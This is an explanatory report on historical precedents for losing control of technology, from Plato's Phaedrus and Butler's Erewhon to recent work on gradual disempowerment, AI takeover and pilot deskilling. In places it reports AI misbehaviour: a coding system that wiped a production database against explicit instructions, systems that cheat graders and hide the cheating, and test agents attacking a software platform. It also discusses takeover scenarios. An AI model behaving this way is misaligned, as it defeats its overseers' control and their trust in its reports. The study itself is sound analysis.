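# Historical precedents for losing control of technology, and what they show about AI

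## What does it mean to lose control of a technology?

People lose control of a technology when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it or other people's use of it. Plato had this worry about writing, the English novelist Samuel Butler had it about machines in 1872, and some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb had it about their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founders of computing, among those who raised the worry early, and adds that recent gains in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) have revived it.

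"Loss of control" has no single meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, looked at how safety-critical industries use the term. In road safety, it means that a car departs from the path its driver intended. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft leaves its flight path or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. Nuclear regulators use it both for a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, and for radioactive material that has gone missing. The Chernobyl operators could not stop a physical process, whereas missing material behaves as expected and the danger comes from who has it.

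### Four forms

People become dependent on a tool when they can no longer do without it because the skill or institution it replaced is gone. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years and cannot cross her own city when her phone battery dies has lost control in this sense, even though nothing malfunctioned and she was always free to switch the phone off. Lost institutions are harder to get back than lost skills. The driver could relearn the streets in a few weeks, but a town whose last bank branch has closed cannot return to cash just by deciding to.

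Subordination goes further. A machine or technical system makes decisions that people used to make, and people adapt to it. Bank managers once decided who got a loan. Now much of that decision depends on a credit score, and borrowers learn to raise their scores, for instance by taking out a credit card they do not need. The public loses control to a system, and the bank's own staff may lose some too, when the software does not let a clerk make an exception. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) called this adjustment "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book explains as the fitting of human ends to whatever technical means are available. Winner did not believe that machines had a life of their own. According to an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Autonomous Technology*, he criticised the French thinker Jacques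 Ellul for ignoring human agency, and held that people had let technology drift by overlooking its political side. On that view, people can become subordinate even to a simple machine if they stop making decisions themselves.

Repurposing happens when other people use a discovery in a way that its discoverers did not intend and cannot prevent. For example, a stalker can follow a car with the small radio tags that companies sell for finding lost keys. The tag still reports its location as designed, but the inventor has lost control of its use to other people. Specialists call knowledge or equipment "dual use" when it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Scientists usually have less control over repurposing than manufacturers do, because a company can change next year's tag but nobody can recall a published finding.

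Most people picture losing control as runaway operation, in which a system or physical process acts outside its operators' intentions faster than they can stop it. The operator loses control to a process. In a skid, for example, the driver still has both hands on the wheel and could recover the car in a few seconds, but may run out of road first. The process only has to be faster than the operators' response. Burning oil can get beyond a cook's control in moments, but a fault that stays hidden for a year also counts if the damage is done by the time its operators find it.

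Distinguishing these forms of losing control matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. An off switch can stop a runaway machine if someone can reach it in time. It is little help when people depend on the machine too much to dare turn it off, and no help to a discoverer whose discovery is already in someone else's laboratory. But one form can make another worse. For example, people who have given up a skill are poorly placed to step in when the machine that replaced it goes wrong.

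### Degrees of control

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. This ability comes in degrees. The engineers who run a national electricity grid could shut it down this afternoon, but hospitals would have to switch to generators, water pumps would stop, and within days food would spoil in most of the country's refrigerators. Their control is complete in principle, but they can use only a little of it in practice. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that the economic cost of a blackout rises with its duration.

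How hard it is to change course also depends on how long a technology has been around. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, draw on earlier sociologists to observe that large technical systems start out malleable and harden into infrastructure that everyone takes for granted. This is a problem for optimists such as Zimmerman (2026), an entrepreneur who argues in *Palladium Magazine* that people keep their fate in their own hands because they "can always build new technology". A country could build a different power grid, but it would have to rely on the old one in the meantime.

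Stix and colleagues tried to put such degrees on a scale for AI. In 130 works, they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They sorted these by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their mildest category, deviation, is fairly easy to contain and causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction, the outcome of four of the 12 scenarios.

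The labels are useful, but the grid reveals a weakness in the scale. For lack of better data, the researchers used the same dollar estimate for persistence and severity, so their graph cannot show where the two differ. For example, a system that people depend on too heavily to switch off may do no damage for decades, and a scale that counts only damage would rate it at zero. The researchers also excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain for their method. As a result, the scale barely captures dependence and subordination.

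### AI agents, alignment and the official definitions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a computer. If someone asks why a program crashes, a chatbot offers a suggestion and waits for a reply, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the program, reads the new error and tries something else. It may work this way for hours, and the person who set the task may look only at the end. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as working "with little to no human oversight". This makes agents convenient but also harder to control, because people can't correct a step they don't see in time. How much this matters depends on where the agent is used. An agent with permission to move money or run a power station's software can do far more harm than one that answers customers' questions.

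An AI system is aligned when it tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions count depends on the context, and the developer, the user and society at large may want different things. Alignment concerns what a system tends to do, not what it is able to do. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate as well as before, but it had learned to go to that spot, which looked the same as learning to collect coins as long as the coin stayed there.

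Control of an AI system is different from alignment. A badly misaligned system is under control if it is kept in a sealed room and has a working off switch. If nobody can switch a system off, it is not under control, even if it is well aligned and behaves well. Aligning a system with its user also does not stop a criminal user from repurposing it.

The closest thing to an official definition of loss of control comes from the same *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Under this definition, control is lost when one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The words "extremely costly"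 extend the definition to cases like the grid, where control could be regained but few would accept what that would take. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of emergencies on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

This definition covers one of the four forms, runaway operation. The wording might be read more broadly, but a footnote restricts the chapter to "active" loss of control. It excludes the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes. Passive loss is what this report calls dependence and subordination, and Bengio and colleagues cover only part of it, in a separate chapter on human autonomy. Repurposing falls mostly under their heading of malicious use, along with fraud and cyberattacks. That category overlaps slightly with loss of control,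 because they accept that someone could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control.

Other definitions do not require the loss of control to be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes at length, defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that by this standard loss of control has arguably happened already, citing a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That event falls outside the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people had no trouble regaining control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes gradual change, in which AI systems gain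 economic, cultural and governmental influence. Its definition therefore covers subordination again, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates gradual emergence as the most likely course. Because the definitions differ, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether anyone has yet lost control of an AI system.

### What a precedent can do

Using a precedent to understand a new case is reasoning by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form as inferring that, because two things are alike in certain known respects, a further feature of the first, or a similar one, also belongs to the second. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical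 ones. AI is plainly not yet well understood, and Easwaran notes that people typically resort to analogy in such areas.

Analogies vary greatly in strength. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because similar equations govern both. At the other extreme, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was "not unreasonable to think" the other planets had inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. Sunlight surely has something to do with life on Earth, but moons may not, and we can't tell which resemblances matter by counting them.

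How closely a precedent must resemble AI depends on what it is used to show. It needs the least resemblance when it is used only to show that something is possible, because one case is enough if the general claim in dispute covers it. For example, the atomic bomb refutes the claim that scientists always keep a say in what becomes of their discoveries, however little bombs have in common with software. But possibility is a weak conclusion, whether the precedent is comforting or alarming. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that this shows institutions can improve, but not that safeguards will be adequate in any particular case.

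*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. It found that copying a policy requires close similarity between the two cases, whereas cautionary lessons need only some minimal common ground. The contrast seems right, but a warning against a remedy that failed probably needs more than minimal common ground, because it applies only if the reason for the failure does too. For example, an agreement that collapsed because two particular governments distrusted each other is little evidence against a similar agreement between two governments that don't. The reason for a failure is also hard to identify. Hatz cites earlier scholars' complaint that there is only one nuclear history to study, with no second run in which someone chose differently.

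A precedent can also reveal a mechanism, but only if the two cases share a structure. They need not look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements. A calculator does not resemble a satellite navigator, but if in both cases the machine does the work, the person stops practising and the skill fades, then we can learn about one from the other. Anyone who draws such a comparison should say which relation they mean. Qadri and colleagues complain that people who call AI the new printing press seldom say whether they mean the scale of dissemination, the upset to existing authorities or the speed of cultural change. They also separate consequences that follow from a mechanism itself from those that depended on choices. Printing made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies of a text, but it helped to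 split the Catholic Church only where translators worked in the vernacular and local princes were willing to protect the reformers. Someone who expects AI to repeat the second kind of consequence has to identify people whose choices would play a similar role.

How often something happens is the hardest thing to learn from the past. An estimate requires many cases similar enough to the new one to count as the same kind of event, and the choice of those cases, called the reference class, can determine the answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to calculate a risk when the records are good. Its method first estimates the risk without AI language models, relying heavily on base rates (how often an event has occurred in the past), and then estimates how much the language models add. The paper notes that loss of control over AI has no such baseline.

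## Who has warned that tools would make people dependent or subordinate?

Old warnings cannot supply the missing base rate, because a warning is not a case of losing control. They do describe ways it could happen, and most rest on one of two arguments. The dependence argument is that people who stop using a skill lose it. The subordination argument is that people have a good reason for handing each task to a machine, but cannot take back the tasks as a whole. Either argument can be true without the other. A surgeon who has forgotten how to operate without a robot still decides whether to operate, while a tax office with excellent accountants may be unable to abandon software that every bank and employer in the country reports through.

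### Plato on writing

The best-known early warning that a tool would make people dependent comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue of about 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention of writing to King Thamus as "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus answers that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory, and that they will read so much without a teacher that they will seem wise while knowing little. He adds that inventing an art and judging its effects on users are different abilities, and that Theuth's fondness for his invention has misled him.

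Writers on technology often quote this as Plato's own warning. Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked*, apply it to text written by AI. They borrow the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's observation that *pharmakon*, the Greek word for Theuth's elixir, means both remedy and poison. In their view, AI can help someone with knowledge and judgement to test and revise ideas, but for someone who uses it as a substitute for them, it can produce fluent prose without understanding.

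The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects that Plato gave no such warning, since someone who thought so badly of writing would not have written dialogues for people to read. The context partly supports Jacobs. Socrates tells the story to ask when writing is proper, and Phaedrus teases him for inventing Egyptian tales. Socrates then makes a different complaint, that a text cannot answer questions or choose its readers. But Plato also has Phaedrus agree with Thamus, and has Socrates conclude that written words are useful only to remind someone who already knows the subject. Plato seems to have taken Thamus's argument seriously without opposing books.

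The story is useful because it describes a mechanism clearly enough for researchers to test on other tools, as they have since done. It is not evidence that writing harmed anyone's memory. Thamus predicts only that readers will become forgetful and conceited, and he does not imply that they could not stop reading.

### What the Luddites fought over

The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the English Midlands and North from 1811, are a poor example of people who feared that machines would rule them, though histories of that fear usually include them. The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose trade had used the stocking frame for about two centuries. The knitters accepted the frame but objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired workers who had served no apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. They often smashed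 these employers' frames and spared those of employers who paid the customary rate.

Further north, the machines themselves were a threat. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them, and Lancashire weavers attacked power looms. But they too were defending their wages and their say over how the work was done. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the government sent in troops. The Luddites lost control of their trade to employers backed by the state, and they would have viewed a shearing frame controlled by a croppers' cooperative differently.

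### Butler's argument, step by step

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he first published an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines evolve through their usefulness to people, who keep and improve the ones that serve them best, much as animals and plants evolve through natural selection. Because machines were improving far faster than any animal, he concluded that people were creating their own successors and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

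He expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The chapters present the treatise that persuaded its people to do it. Put together, the letter and the treatise contain the whole subordination argument:

1. People build and improve a machine because it is useful to them. Each decision is sensible, and the machine needs no aims of its own.
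2. Machines improve much faster than human bodies or minds, so there is always more work worth handing over.
3. Anyone who holds back falls behind. The treatise warns that a person who fails to promote the best machinery will lose out to competitors who do.
4. People's lives come to depend on the machines. More and more of them spend their days tending machines, and the treatise estimates that people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would be extinct in six weeks.
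5. By then people cannot go back. Butler's letter calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, "the mischief is already done".

The argument is hard to answer because nobody in this account makes an obvious mistake. It does not require anyone to lose a skill, and the stoker who feeds a steam engine may be more skilled than his grandfather was. Nor does it require a fight, since the treatise predicts a change so gradual that people will never feel a shock strong enough to make them resist. Its author fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He wants people to check this change "while we can still check it", even if that means destroying some harmless machines.

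The last step of Butler's argument is the weakest. People cannot live without wheat either, but they are not subordinate to it, and they can replace one variety with another whenever they like. They can likewise depend on machines in general and still control each one. To get from dependence to subordination, Butler needs the competition in step 3, which puts anyone who gives up a particular machine alone at a disadvantage. Even then, all the competitors could in principle agree to reverse the process. The Erewhonians reversed it by scrapping every invention of the previous 271 years, though they had to fight a civil war over it.

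Butler also gave reasons to doubt his own conclusion. In his letter to *The Press*, he wrote that the dependence is mutual. Machines need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, so he expected them to treat people kindly, at least until they could reproduce without help. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled writing a second newspaper article that treated machines from a different point of view, which he also worked into the novel. There a rival author argues that machines are extra limbs, so a spade lengthens a man's forearm and a better spade makes him stronger. In the preface to the second edition, Butler called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He was partly joking throughout, so the argument can't rely on his authority.

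### Forster's Machine

The English novelist E. M. Forster portrayed both dependence and subordination in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air and music and shows them one another's faces on a glowing plate. They have grown weak and dislike touching each other. A woman called Vashti is content with this life, but her son Kuno secretly trains his muscles so that he can climb to the surface.

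In Forster's story, people lose control of the Machine through specialisation, not because it rebels. Each technician knows his own part better every year and understands his neighbour's part less, until nobody understands the whole. When faults appear in the music and the bathwater, people complain to a committee that cannot fix the faults, and then get used to them. Finally the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down too, and everyone who relies on the Machine dies.

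Forster adds to Thamus's worry by imagining a whole society that has lost the knowledge it would need to repair or replace the Machine. One person's lost skill hardly matters if others still have it, but in Forster's world nobody can make up for the loss. People have also stopped noticing, because they judge the Machine by standards they have lowered to suit it.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines could learn from experience, they would soon outstrip human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, he said, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Butler's steam engines cannot think, and people become subordinate to them through their own choices, whereas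 Turing expected machines to take control because they would think better than people. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered whether people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and said that even then humanity should feel greatly humbled.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), at first worried more about how people would use machines than about the machines themselves. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argued that machines, though helpless by themselves, could allow a small group to control everyone else. He also warned against handing decisions to a machine that learns, because it might not decide as its owners would have.

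By 1960 Wiener had a more precise worry, which he set out in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science*. He warned that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to step in before it has finished, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He compared the problem to stories of magic in which a wish comes true exactly as it was spoken. Even if people can understand the machine in principle, they may not do so until after the damage is done. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts.

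That author, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* four months later with an article that added "A Refutation" to the same title. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, malfunctions aside, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it derives by following the programmer's rules. He argued that even a program that rewrites its own rules does so under further rules that somebody wrote.

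Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument requires only a gap between what people specified and what they wanted. There was such a gap when the agent learned to go to the coin's usual spot instead of to the coin. One could say that this aim was also "put in", since it followed from the training setup. Samuel's claim is true of every machine in that sense, but it is no longer reassuring, because people can put in things they do not know about.

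In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, added the idea that machines could overtake people quickly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

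Good's article opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he mentions docility as a condition of that hope rather than as a warning. Late in life he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival". His argument also leaves open how much each improvement helps with the next. If each new design is harder to find than the last, the process could slow down instead of exploding.

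### Winner and Joy

Langdon Winner brought the discussion back to ordinary technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Besides reverse adaptation, he described a "technological imperative," meaning that a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. A car is nearly useless without paved roads, refineries, traffic law and driving tests. By the time a country has all of these, it has also moved its shops and houses to places that people can reach only by car. This is a physical form of Butler's fourth step, because people may keep every skill they had before the car and still need one to buy groceries.

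Winner named his proposed remedy after the Luddites but did not adopt their methods. He suggested that people deliberately disconnect a technical system for a time to learn what they depend on it for and whether they want to rebuild it the same way. This would work only while people can still manage without the system, so it has the same time limit as the proposal in the Erewhonian treatise.

The American computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the next generation's most widely read warning, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* in April 2000. He quoted a passage that had impressed him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the passage, people would never hand over power to machines on purpose, but might drift into depending on them so heavily that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Turning the machines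 off would then amount to suicide. Joy learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemned the crimes but concluded that he still had to answer the reasoning, which is close to Butler's.

Joy himself mainly feared repurposing and runaway operation rather than dependence. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed relinquishing some lines of research altogether. This would do little to stop people from drifting into dependence, because they do so through technologies they consider harmless.

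### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that AI could leave people subordinate. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

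AI could remove this need. The argument then closely follows Butler's. A company adopts AI because it does a job better or more cheaply. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. People then earn less of the income and make fewer of the decisions, so they have less power to change course. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that this could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked.

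Kulveit and colleagues add to Butler's warning by explaining why the usual corrections would fail. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people would be fed, but they would rely on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Companies enriched by AI could also spend money on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. A solution in one area can therefore shift the burden to another. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but no longer direct society, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

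Butler's people are trapped because they need the machines, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* people lose influence mainly because the economy and the state no longer need them. Butler thought machines would be kind to people because each depended on the other. Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen when people still depend on the machines but are no longer needed in return.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when AI's dependence on people stops protecting them. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. Without human labour and institutions, the AI keeps only a fraction θ of its productivity, so θ measures its independence. If the AI cooperates and gives people a share *x*, it keeps 1 − *x* at full productivity. If it goes without people, it keeps all the resources but uses them at productivity θ. An AI that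 cares nothing for people therefore gains from cooperation only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ.

People need a minimum share of resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes the resources people hold four times as productive, that minimum is a quarter. Assuming a quarter is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going, both sides can gain only while θ is below three quarters. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability, so a vastly capable AI that still needs people would have reason to give them a good share, while a less capable one that could do without them would not.

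Mohseni adds that people could keep some leverage by threatening to impose costs on the AI, but a given cost matters less to it as its output grows. Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI is aligned with them. Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people rather than proving it mathematically, and notes that AI might continue to depend on them if new tasks for people keep appearing.

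### What the critics answer

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, grants that wages may vanish but argues that people would still receive the income from AI systems if they owned them. These owners could have AI invest the money for them, and as the main customers they would still decide which products and which culture sell. On this view, a small number of owners and officials would probably hold extreme power, which would be bad for everyone else but would not disempower humanity as a whole. The author guesses that a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

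The main question is whether those few could lose their power too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why a few dozen leaders with truthful, superhuman advisers would keep competing until they had nothing left. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that competition is dangerous even for someone whose own AI is perfectly aligned. Another possible reply is that people can own something on paper without directing it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost that power through open conflict. Parliament fought one in a civil war and had him executed, and another fled the country, so the example fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

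This dispute matters less to most people than it may seem, because a person whose work nobody needs and whose vote changes nothing is subordinate whether a hundred executives make the decisions or no human does. The difference matters most for choosing remedies. Limits on the power of owners and officials would address control by executives, but if no human made the decisions, those limits would do nothing unless somebody could still enforce them.

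*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes two further objections. The first is that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be wise, and might even increase people's effective control, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. The second is that a slow process gives people time to notice it and respond, with AI to help them. This second objection is persuasive for the early stages but weaker for the later ones, because Butler argues that by the time people notice the problem, acting on it would require too great a sacrifice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* usefully separates two stages, losing influence and losing every realistic means of regaining it. Permanent disempowerment requires both, and dependence alone does not show that either has happened.

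Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people organising to resist their own decline. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also thinks highly skilled workers may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

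History supports his claim that people resist, but resistance may not succeed, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and expect automated surveillance and policing to weaken it. The Luddites faced soldiers who could in principle have refused to fire, and the writers could stop production because the studios still needed scripts. AI might remove both kinds of leverage.

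### Christiano's warning

The most prominent recent warning comes from Paul Christiano and relies on a different mechanism. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made modern chatbots possible, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the first of his Hinton Lectures on AI safety, given in Toronto in November 2026 and published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

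Christiano said he has no quantitative model or reference class for a catastrophic loss of control, so any number is a subjective opinion. He would expect roughly a 50% chance of one if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes the odds are much better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance at 15% within three years.

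The danger he describes begins in training, which strengthens whatever behaviour developers score highly. Sometimes an AI system scores well by cheating in a way the graders miss. If they later catch the cheating and penalise it, the system may learn to hide it instead of stopping. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a news report on the lecture, he expects this to escalate until the system treats restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. A capable enough system could then protect its scores by taking away people's power to interfere.

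The evidence is stronger for the beginning of this sequence than for the end. Developers have seen systems cheat and conceal it. In the worst incident so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Christiano and Wiblin acknowledge in their summary of the lectures that even this incident lacked two steps in Christiano's account, because the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

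Butler and Christiano both describe machines shaped by human selection. Butler's inventors keep the machines that serve them best, and Christiano's developers reinforce the behaviour that scores best. But Butler's machines acquire no goals and never have to overpower anyone, because people could switch them off but do not dare to. Christiano expects training to produce systems that have goals nobody intended and would actively stop people from switching them off. His warning is therefore about runaway operation, and its closest precedent is Wiener's point about a purpose that only imitates the one people wanted.

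Competition, which Butler also described, might lead people to carry on despite the danger. In his second lecture, Christiano pointed out that it is also risky not to use AI when other companies and countries do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A training method that reliably produced honest systems would remove much of the danger that Christiano describes, but it would not answer Butler's argument. It might even strengthen that argument, because people would have better reasons to hand over the next task.

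## What happens to human skill when a machine does the work?

Thamus predicted that people who rely on a tool would stop practising and get worse. Researchers can test this by taking the tool away and seeing how people manage. They call it deskilling when a human ability declines, or never develops, because a machine does the work. To show that a pilot has lost a skill, researchers have to know how good she was before, but to show that a student never acquired one, they have to compare him with a similar student who practised without the machine. Many of the best-known studies lack the comparison they need.

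### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why deskilling is dangerous. It considers industrial plants in which a computer runs a process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify, so they leave the operator with the rest, which in practice means watching the computer and dealing with emergencies.

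Handling an emergency takes skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets it swinging. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. He has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and if a reading looks strange, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last correction. Since people take over only when something is already wrong, he needs above-average skill when his own is likely to be below average.

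The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who responds to an alarm has no such preparation and must act on what he can see at a glance.

An operator can't stay prepared to take over from an automatic system by watching it closely all day. Experiments on vigilance have found that when almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. And if a company installed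 the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills the next generation of operators would not have. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She allowed for two exceptions, neither of which applies to an aircraft in flight. Operators who deal with alarms all day stay in practice, and a plant that can shut itself down cheaply and safely doesn't need anyone to take over.

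### Airline pilots

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research rather than her own experiment. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested part of it on 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers took away different automatic systems in turn and graded how well the pilots kept to the assigned course, height and speed.

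The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, yet the group made few serious errors on the approach to landing. The few who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Three descended below the permitted height, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. None had been practising this sort of navigation.

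The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When all the airspeed readings became false, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, and 15 of the 16 worked out what it was. But 15 also followed the false readings until they set off the stall warning, which activates when the wings are close to losing their lift. Half set it off at least four times.

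The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't prove that they had lost skill. Lost skill is still the most likely explanation for their navigation scores, because all 16 reported considerable training with radio beacons. That explanation also fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained pilots to a set standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to picture the aircraft's position had declined significantly. The experiment measured the loss directly, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether instead of supervising a machine.

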